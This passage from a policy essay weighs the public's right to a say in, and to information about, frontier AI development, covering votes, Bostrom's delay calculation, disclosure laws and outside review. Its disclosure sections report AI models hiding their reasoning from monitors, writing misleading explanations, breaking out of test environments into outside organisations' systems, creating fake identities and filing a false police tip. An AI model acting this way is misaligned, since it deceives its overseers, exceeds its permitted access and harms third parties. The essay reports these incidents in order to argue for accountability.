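A related but weaker argument uses the idea of a social licence, a term that spread from the mining industry. Mining companies found that they could hold every legal permit and still lose a mine because the people living nearby would not tolerate it. A social licence is that tolerance. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that AI companies are in danger of losing theirs, citing growing opposition to data centres and widespread doubt that most people will gain from AI. Frazier is also troubled that a few employees of private companies write the "constitutions"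 of leading models, the documents that set out the values developers train the models to follow. Frazier proposes that a randomly chosen council of citizens select the constitutions for models the US government buys.

The idea of a social licence helps predict when a company will run into trouble, but it can't take the place of a right. A company might keep its social licence because it advertises well, because people depend on its products, or because they don't know what it is doing. Frazier's proposal also assumes that the companies will keep building powerful models. It would give citizens some control over how those models behave, which Lazar and Pascal would count among the guardrails.

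### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and that people will be able to control the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

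The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and religious leaders. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Agreement among people who agree on so little else is impressive, but it is not evidence of what the public thinks, since fewer than one person in 100,000 has signed.

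The ban would be lifted only if scientists thought superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, so neither group could authorise it alone. In that respect the signatories ask for something close to Goodin's position, because the public would decide within a limit that protects life.

Nobody has specified what would count as strong public buy-in. "Public" could mean Americans, the citizens of every country with a frontier AI company, or the whole world. "Strong" could mean 51 per cent or 90. Nor has anyone said whether opinion polls would be enough or there would have to be a vote, whether people would need to know much about the subject first, or whether they could change their minds once construction had begun. "Buy-in" may also mean less than consent, which people can give or withhold, because managers often seek buy-in for a plan they have already made. In *Prominent scientists,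 faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its announcement of the letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent".

Defenders of the letter reply that people can make a moral demand before defining its terms. Reformers were right to call for an end to child labour before anyone had agreed on the age at which childhood ends. This is a good defence of calling for a ban, but it works less well for the conditions for lifting it, because governments would have to know when those conditions had been met. Without a test, opponents of superintelligence could always say that buy-in was not yet strong enough, and a company could claim to have it after one favourable poll.

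### A world vote on a gamble

Suppose experts know how to build superintelligence and agree that it has a 90 per cent chance of ending disease and poverty and giving everyone a very long and healthy life, and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Several prominent AI researchers and executives have put the risk of catastrophe at about that level or higher. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every person on Earth, including babies, gets one vote on whether to build it, and the majority decides.

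With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the expected number of deaths is

0.10 × 8.3 billion = 830 million,

or roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. An expected number is an average over the possible outcomes, and here it describes none of them. Either nobody dies or all 8.3 billion do. A disease that gave each person a separate 10 per cent chance of dying would have the same expected toll, but about 7.5 billion people would survive to bury the dead and carry on. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future should think the gamble much worse than the disease, even though the expected deaths are equal.

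Now suppose that 60 per cent vote yes. By majority rule, the builders may go ahead. But 3.3 billion people have refused, and each of them will face a one-in-ten chance of death anyway. On average, 332 million of the 830 million expected deaths would be theirs. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people who can be overruled in this way:

| Share of yes votes needed | Most people who could refuse and still face the gamble | Expected deaths among them |
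|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 4.15 billion | 415 million |
| Two-thirds | 2.77 billion | 277 million |
| 99 per cent | 83 million | 8.3 million |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

Goodin thinks democrats should prefer supermajorities for big decisions, such as changing a constitution, and for protecting minorities that would otherwise always lose. It is hard to think of a bigger decision than whether to build frontier AI. But a two-thirds rule would still let builders risk the lives of up to a third of the world's people who had said no, nearly as many as live in India and China combined.

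If every individual's consent is necessary, a single refusal is enough to stop the project, and there would certainly be one. Say that each person independently has a probability *q* of refusing. The chance that none of *n* people refuses is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*qn*).

Even if only one person in a billion were inclined to refuse, *qn* would be 8.3 and the chance of unanimous consent would be about 1 in 4,000, so a rule of individual consent would in practice be a permanent ban.

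The two rules lead to different results because they treat the gamble as different kinds of thing. A majority vote suits a choice that a group has to make together, such as which side of the road to drive on. Somebody has to lose, but the losers have been treated fairly because everyone's vote counted equally. Consent suits things that one person does to another. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the rest of the ward votes for it. Building superintelligence is hard to classify because it fits both descriptions. It is a collective choice, since nobody can build it for the willing and spare everyone else, but it also physically endangers each person.

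Neither rule seems right by itself. Majority rule makes it too easy to gamble with other people's lives, while a universal veto would let one person deny a cure to every dying patient in the world. The gamble would presumably fail under the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence whatever the voters wanted, because no scientist would call a 10 per cent chance of extinction safe. That seems to be the right result, but it depends on the safety condition and not on public approval.

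### Whether using a chatbot is consent

ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its launch. Defenders of AI companies sometimes argue that people have already shown their approval by using the products.

Doctors have a fairly clear standard for consent, and most people's use of chatbots doesn't meet it. Patients have to understand what they are agreeing to, but someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list may never have heard that its maker is trying to build superintelligence. Patients must also be free to refuse, but many people use AI because their employer insists, or because their colleagues use it and they are afraid of falling behind. Finally, consent covers only the procedure the patient agreed to, so accepting an aspirin is not agreeing to heart surgery. Similarly, using a chatbot is not agreeing to the development of superintelligence, even if chatbot revenue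 helps pay for it.

As the comparison with aspirin suggests, the companies' defenders have a point: customers help to fund frontier AI, and some enthusiasts who have read all the warnings and keep paying might fairly be said to accept the risk. But they can accept it only for themselves, and the danger extends to people who have never used a chatbot. Heavy use is poor evidence that anyone has agreed to superintelligence, though it is good evidence that people find today's AI valuable, which matters when weighing the benefits of building more.

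### Foreigners, children and people not yet born

Another objection is that no one can identify who "the people affected" are. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost completely neglected the problem of who makes up "the people". *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* describes the debate that followed, in which the usual answer was those whom the decision affects. Versions of that answer differ on, for example, whether people with more at stake should have more influence.

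Foreigners are the easiest case in theory. Goodin would give them a vote, and argues that including too many people does no harm. If people vote in their own interests, those with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Real voters may instead follow a party or a grudge on matters that don't concern them. This hardly matters for superintelligence, because it would affect everyone.

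The practical difficulty is much greater, because there is no world electorate. Goodin concedes that creating one may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers. Any vote in the near future would be national. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, so a referendum in the United States would leave out about 96 per cent of the people at risk, though it would still include far more of them than a board meeting does. An advocate can reasonably call it an improvement, but not a decision by the affected people.

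The world has more than two billion children, and they can't vote. Democracies generally assume that parents will look after their children's interests, which is a tolerable solution because parents know their children and usually want them to do well. Some theorists would give parents extra votes for this purpose, though Goodin suspects that grandparents might be more impartial.

Representing future people by proxy gets harder the more distant they are. Goodin imagines a new generation every 30 years and two children for each person. After 300 years, or ten generations, one person would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants in the latest generation (Goodin gives 256 by mistake), and each of them would have 1,024 ancestors in the original generation. Nobody can feel a parent's concern for a thousand strangers who are equally descended from a thousand other people. Goodin therefore gives up on representing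 distant generations by proxy and argues that democracies must have fixed duties towards them, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when governments neglect those duties. A majority that voted to ignore the future would be acting undemocratically, because it would be ignoring people with a claim to be included.

If superintelligence killed everyone next year, the people of 2300 would never exist, and it is unclear whether someone who never exists has interests that a decision can affect. The principle that affected people should decide applies more clearly if humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs, because people in 2300 would then live under an arrangement they had no part in choosing and could not change. For extinction, the argument has to rest mostly on the claims of people alive today, which are strong enough to support it.

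Uncertainty about exactly who should have a vote does not justify the present arrangement. Every democracy faces it, and countries argue about votes for prisoners, expatriates and sixteen-year-olds without concluding that a few companies should decide instead. Goodin makes a similar point against theorists who think the makeup of the electorate has no bearing on how democratic a country is. If they were right, a country in which one person in a thousand could vote would be as democratic as any other. Wherever the right boundary lies, it includes far more people than the staff and investors of a handful of companies.

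### The lives that delay would cost

The most serious objection is that people will die while others decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise fears about AI, argues that going without superintelligence is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

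Bostrom begins with a simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. In the world vote, where *x* is 10 per cent, the gamble would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,260. Even if success added only 20 years to each life, the average would rise to 54. The 97 per cent figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend running a risk of that size.

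Few people propose never building superintelligence, so it is more relevant to calculate how long to wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's basic model, a person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of delay. Waiting makes sense only while it lowers the risk from AI by roughly as much. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes only one percentage point, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If safety work instead halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about a year and a half.

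These results depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths annually. The real figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. That is roughly 1 person in 130, because most people are not close to death. With the real death rate in Bostrom's formula, the 10 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting nearly five years instead of none, which is ample time to hold a vote. The justified wait is still finite, so Bostrom is still right that a very long delay would lead to a great many deaths, and people who demand one should admit this.

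Bostrom's calculation also counts only the interests of people now alive, and so gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper as an argument for speed regardless of its caveats. Bostrom replied that the paper's standpoint was only one component of a plausible ethical view and not one to endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

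Even if all the numbers were right, they would not settle who should decide. Bostrom himself compares the decision to surgery, which requires the patient's consent. A doctor can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if the doctor is certain that the operation would add years to the patient's life. Patients are entitled to be more cautious than they would be if they only wanted to maximize their life expectancy, and most are. As Bostrom observes, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although their life expectancy would stay the same. Bostrom includes some of this caution in later versions of the model but has to estimate how cautious people are, and a vote would be one way to find out.

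The analogy to a single patient fails because people's interests differ. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks it is generally in their interest to launch earlier than young and comfortable people would like. A terminally ill person might accept a 50 per cent risk that a healthy student would consider insane. Refusing the gamble protects the student, but the patient may die as a result. Defenders of consent can reply that failing to rescue someone is less bad than putting someone else in danger, and most people's moral intuitions support them.

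Bostrom also worries that a delay might never end. If the people with influence are always those with little to lose by waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again. He thinks this is more likely if a ban grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt one for technical reasons. A mass electorate would share this bias toward waiting, since most voters at any given time are not about to die. Giving more weight to the worst off would correct for the bias, and letting poor countries vote would also do so to some extent. A referendum held only in rich countries would exclude many of the people who, by Bostrom's reckoning, have the most to gain from going ahead.

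## What the public is owed in information

The right to know is easier to defend than the right to a say, because a company could publish everything it knows about the dangers of its models and still go on building them as before. Nobody has to decide who belongs in the electorate or how large a majority is enough, since telling one person doesn't stop a company from telling another. Bostrom's worry that people will die while others deliberate also carries little weight here, because research can continue while the public reads about it. The serious objections concern people other than the intended public who would also read what companies disclose.

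### What other dangerous industries must disclose

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people, most of whom had little idea what the plant stored. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It makes American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures for each site. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half in about a decade, although the reporting rules didn't limit them. Stricter pollution laws and changes in how companies counted releases explain some of the fall.

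The argument behind such laws is that the maker of a hazard should tell the neighbours about it, whether or not they also get a vote on the factory. The maker knows far more about the hazard than they do, and they will suffer if something goes wrong. They can't guard against a danger they have never heard of, or complain or campaign about it. Telling them usually costs the maker little by comparison.

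Drug companies used to publish their favourable trials and shelve many of the others. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of most drug trials to register them and post the results. In aviation, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. The regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for honest mistakes that they report promptly, which gives people who would otherwise keep quiet a reason to report.

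Doctors who give patients an experimental drug have to tell them that it may have unknown side effects. By the same reasoning, an AI company has something to disclose even though nobody knows what a superintelligence would do the way toxicologists know what a poison does. The company also knows what its internal models can do, how those models behaved in safety tests, what has gone wrong so far, and how much AI is speeding up the research itself. The pace of research matters because it determines how long everyone else has to respond.

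### Models that staff think unsafe to release

In November 2026 the public learned that an unreleased research version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician presented the proof, but news of how hard such models are to control came from anonymous employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies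 to stop training new models.

"Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and nobody outside can check what the sources described. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's reply strengthens the case for telling the public about internal models, since outsiders have a claim to hear about a model before its release if it can already endanger them.

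Most disclosure still happens at launch, when a company publishes a system card. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and people learned of Model 2 from the August report. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If companies had to announce every such model, the important notices would get lost among the trivial ones. It would be more useful to require an announcement when staff start relying heavily on a model or when a model gains a dangerous new ability.

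Governments see some models before the public does. In a written answer of 3 December, headed *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), the British government said that its AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. It did not mention that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute until after the model's release. Even a test just before release can come long after the developer's staff have started using a model.

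### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

On 5 November 2026, after examining internal data at Anthropic, the independent evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026).

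The public got these conclusions without a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed under its right to redact non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the central estimate.

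Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two but acknowledged that the overall figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) treats the difference between the two versions as the main issue. The public claim was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it omitted the uncertainty, which mattered more than usual because a twofold speed-up was the company's own warning threshold.

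Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said only that the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

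In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anyone could read these documents, but they exist because American law requires companies that sell shares to warn investors of material risks. Prospective investors therefore had a clearer legal claim to this news than people who feared that AI could kill them.

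### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days after the event, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), and they called the delay unacceptable.

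Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described this kind of behaviour and judged its impact minimal. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified every government agency concerned and briefed the White House. This seems a sensible way to divide the information, since the people who needed the details got them and everyone else learned what sort of thing the models do, but it should have happened sooner.

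The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it. Only the delay in reporting was a failure to share what it knew. But how quickly a company notices depends on how hard it looks, as the more serious incidents of that summer show. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

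That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. Anthropic found the missing ones in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and among them was a fourth break-in, from January. The company reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. So one company's disclosure prompted another to look, and an outsider's request led it to discover that its search was incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute also found incidents itself, documenting 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

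AI companies' duty to inform the public has to include a reasonable effort to find information they don't already have. Otherwise, companies that never checked would have nothing to report. Similarly, drug companies must keep monitoring side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

### Employees who want to speak

Employees are often the only people who know that a company is withholding information. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses this case to show how weak the legal protection for whistleblowers was.

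That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked for protection if they went public after other channels had failed, but accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

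Two years later, employees still faced the same problem. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In the Associated Press's report, OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

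A company needs rules about sensitive information, and the researchers may have broken one. Managers may also enforce such rules more strictly against people they find awkward. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened without seeing the investigation, and most of its staff probably can't either, so the dismissals could make employees more cautious whichever account is right. Contact with outside evaluators is worth protecting. METR's *Updates* records that two weeks later METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research found several new weaknesses.

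People who leave can speak more freely, at least in general terms. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote on social media that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). The public learns how an insider feels from a general warning like this, but doesn't get the test results needed to judge whether the insider is right.

### What the law requires

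California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on what frontier AI companies must disclose. The main American proposal for protecting employees was still before Congress in August 2026.

| Law | Status | What reaches the public | What reaches only officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Each large company's safety framework; a report with each new frontier model; from 2027, a yearly summary of incidents without names | Individual incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of the risks from internal use |
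| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks and model reports similar to California's | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties began in August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | A summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to deal with serious risks | Full safety frameworks and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
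| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025; not yet law in August 2026 | Nothing directly | Warnings from employees to federal agencies and Congress |

The code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act.

All of these laws give the public plans and summaries but reserve the details for officials. In California, for example, companies must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and citizens can't request that summary under the state's public records law. Voters therefore can't judge whether officials who receive a summary should act on it.

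The laws also define incidents narrowly. SB 53 mostly counts those that cause death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in also injured nobody, so it would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in that way. None of these laws clearly requires a company to tell the public how much AI is accelerating its research. The companies gave their fullest accounts of all three matters voluntarily.

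Britain relies on voluntary commitments too. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Legal protection for employees who report AI dangers is patchy. SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the law. Under SB 53, a warning about a danger must also concern a possible catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would protect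 employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's general whistleblower law sometimes does, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But it covers breaches of law, so it may not protect an employee who is worried about a lawful project.

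Congress could also take away some of what Californians have gained. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Ten days later, senators were working on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). If Congress overrides the state laws without adding its own disclosure rules, Americans will be entitled to know less about frontier AI than they are now.

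### The case for secrecy

Cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank transfers, medical records and private messages, provides the clearest case for withholding information. In late 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies told the US government and did not publish the details. *The New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

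If the companies had published everything, criminals and foreign spies could have started using the weaknesses at once, while banks and hospitals would have needed years to replace their systems. The victims would have been the same people whose right to know the companies were respecting. A right that exists to protect people from a hazard can't sensibly require the hazard's makers to spread it. Secrecy here is in the interest of the people who aren't told, and most of them would probably agree to it if anyone could ask them without revealing the secret.

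This justifies withholding how an attack works, but not hiding that a weakness exists or what people should do about it. US officials did urge organisations to move to newer cryptography faster. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others are likely to find the same weakness, silence protects people less each month, and a hospital that doesn't know what to replace becomes more exposed.

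Telling only the government has its own risks. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. For years it did not tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. In 2017 someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

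Anthropic gave a different reason for redacting METR's report, telling METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Trade secrets often deserve protection, because few companies would pay for research that competitors could copy for free. The public also has an interest in secrecy here, since someone who fears a race to superintelligence should not want every company to learn which methods have doubled the leader's speed. Advocates who once kept quiet for fear of starting a race cannot easily dismiss this argument.

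A weakness in cryptography can be published safely once everyone has replaced the system, but a method for speeding up AI research may stay valuable for years, and the argument for hiding it would last just as long. Anthropic would also want to keep the method from competitors even if it cared nothing about safety, so outsiders can't infer its motive from its secrecy. Drug regulators deal with a similar mixture of motives by letting companies keep their manufacturing methods secret while requiring them to disclose side effects. It is harder to separate the two kinds of information in AI, because the evidence that research is accelerating dangerously may be a description of the methods that accelerate it.

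A company that announces an unusually powerful internal model also risks theft, because thieves and foreign intelligence services learn what to steal and where to find it. This is a good reason to withhold technical and security details, but a weaker reason to hide the model's existence, since hundreds of employees know about it and some of them talk to reporters.

Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every worrying test result makes the news, managers may order fewer tests and employees may write less down. The aviation scheme suggests a remedy, which is to be lenient with companies that report problems promptly and punish those that hide them.

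### Letting trusted outsiders look

American chemical law contains a compromise for information that is too dangerous to put online. In the 1990s factories had to estimate how many people their worst possible accident could harm. Security officials feared that terrorists would use the estimates to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access. Members of the public can still look up a limited number of sites each month in government reading rooms and take notes, but they can't take copies. Frontier AI companies could similarly show their most sensitive evidence to a few trusted people, who would summarize it for everyone else.

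METR's work is the best test of this idea so far, and some of the results are encouraging. METR has been willing to contradict the company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small and loosely worded survey. In November, METR also questioned the August report. The public would not have learned of either problem from Anthropic's account alone. The fourth break-in became known because METR was going to see the transcripts.

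The arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic decided whom to admit and what to redact, and a company that disliked its reviewer could choose another or do without. METR admitted in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Sharing secrets with a reviewer also creates another copy that could leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. METR does appear to guard secrets closely, since Cotra, who works there, had to rely on the published version of the Anthropic report.

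The public also has to trust the outside reviewers. One remedy is for someone else, preferably not chosen by the company, to check their work. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

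Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material and asked to see it in confidence by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

Anthropic has some reason to hesitate. Parliamentary committees sometimes leak, nobody can sue an MP for revealing a secret in the chamber, and few MPs could evaluate the evidence without expert help. But Britain already has a committee of parliamentarians that reads secret intelligence and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. A similar body could examine AI companies, or Byrne's committee could appoint an expert to read the full report under a duty of confidence and tell MPs whether METR had summarised it fairly. Rival developers would learn nothing from such an inspection, so the danger of helping them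 is a poor reason to refuse it, though it is a reason not to publish the evidence.

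## The case for leaving the decision to governments, experts or companies

Byrne's request to see METR's evidence in confidence reflects a common view of democracy, in which politicians examine powerful companies on the public's behalf. People who hold this view can agree that everyone has a stake in frontier AI and still oppose a direct vote on it. Others would rather trust specialists, or leave companies free to build. Some critics think the debate about superintelligence distracts the public from decisions about AI already in use.

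### What voters know and what representatives can do

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have no good reason to study politics. Car buyers read reviews because they have to drive the car they choose. But a voter who spends a month reading about AI gets the same government as one who doesn't, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin later estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter studied half a century of American surveys and found that people knew about as little about politics at the end as at the beginning, although they had spent far longer in school.

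Ignorance would do little harm if voters' mistakes cancelled out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how this could happen. Suppose that 10,001 people vote independently, and that each has a 51 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies. On average about 5,101 will be right, which is two standard deviations above the 5,001 needed for a majority, so the group will choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance is only 49 per cent, the group will choose wrongly just as often. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters are often in this worse position on economic questions because they share misconceptions. Voters who learned about superintelligence from the same few films and headlines might share misconceptions about that too.

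Elected representatives have staff, can question witnesses and can hear secret evidence. They can also amend a proposal clause by clause, whereas a referendum usually offers a yes or a no. A law against superintelligence would have to define it, specify who inspects data centres and set out what happens if another country cheats. Few voters would want to spend their free time working out these details, and it is reasonable for them to leave the work to paid representatives. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work.

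Defenders of a direct say reply that voters can do without most of this knowledge. In the *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan points out that people debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines. Voters can also take cues from others. In 1988 Californians voted on five rival proposals to reform car insurance, most of them long and technical. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the proposals, but knew what the insurance industry wanted, voted much like well-informed people. Voters would find it harder to get a similar cue on superintelligence, because the heads of several leading companies now call for a slowdown while continuing to build.

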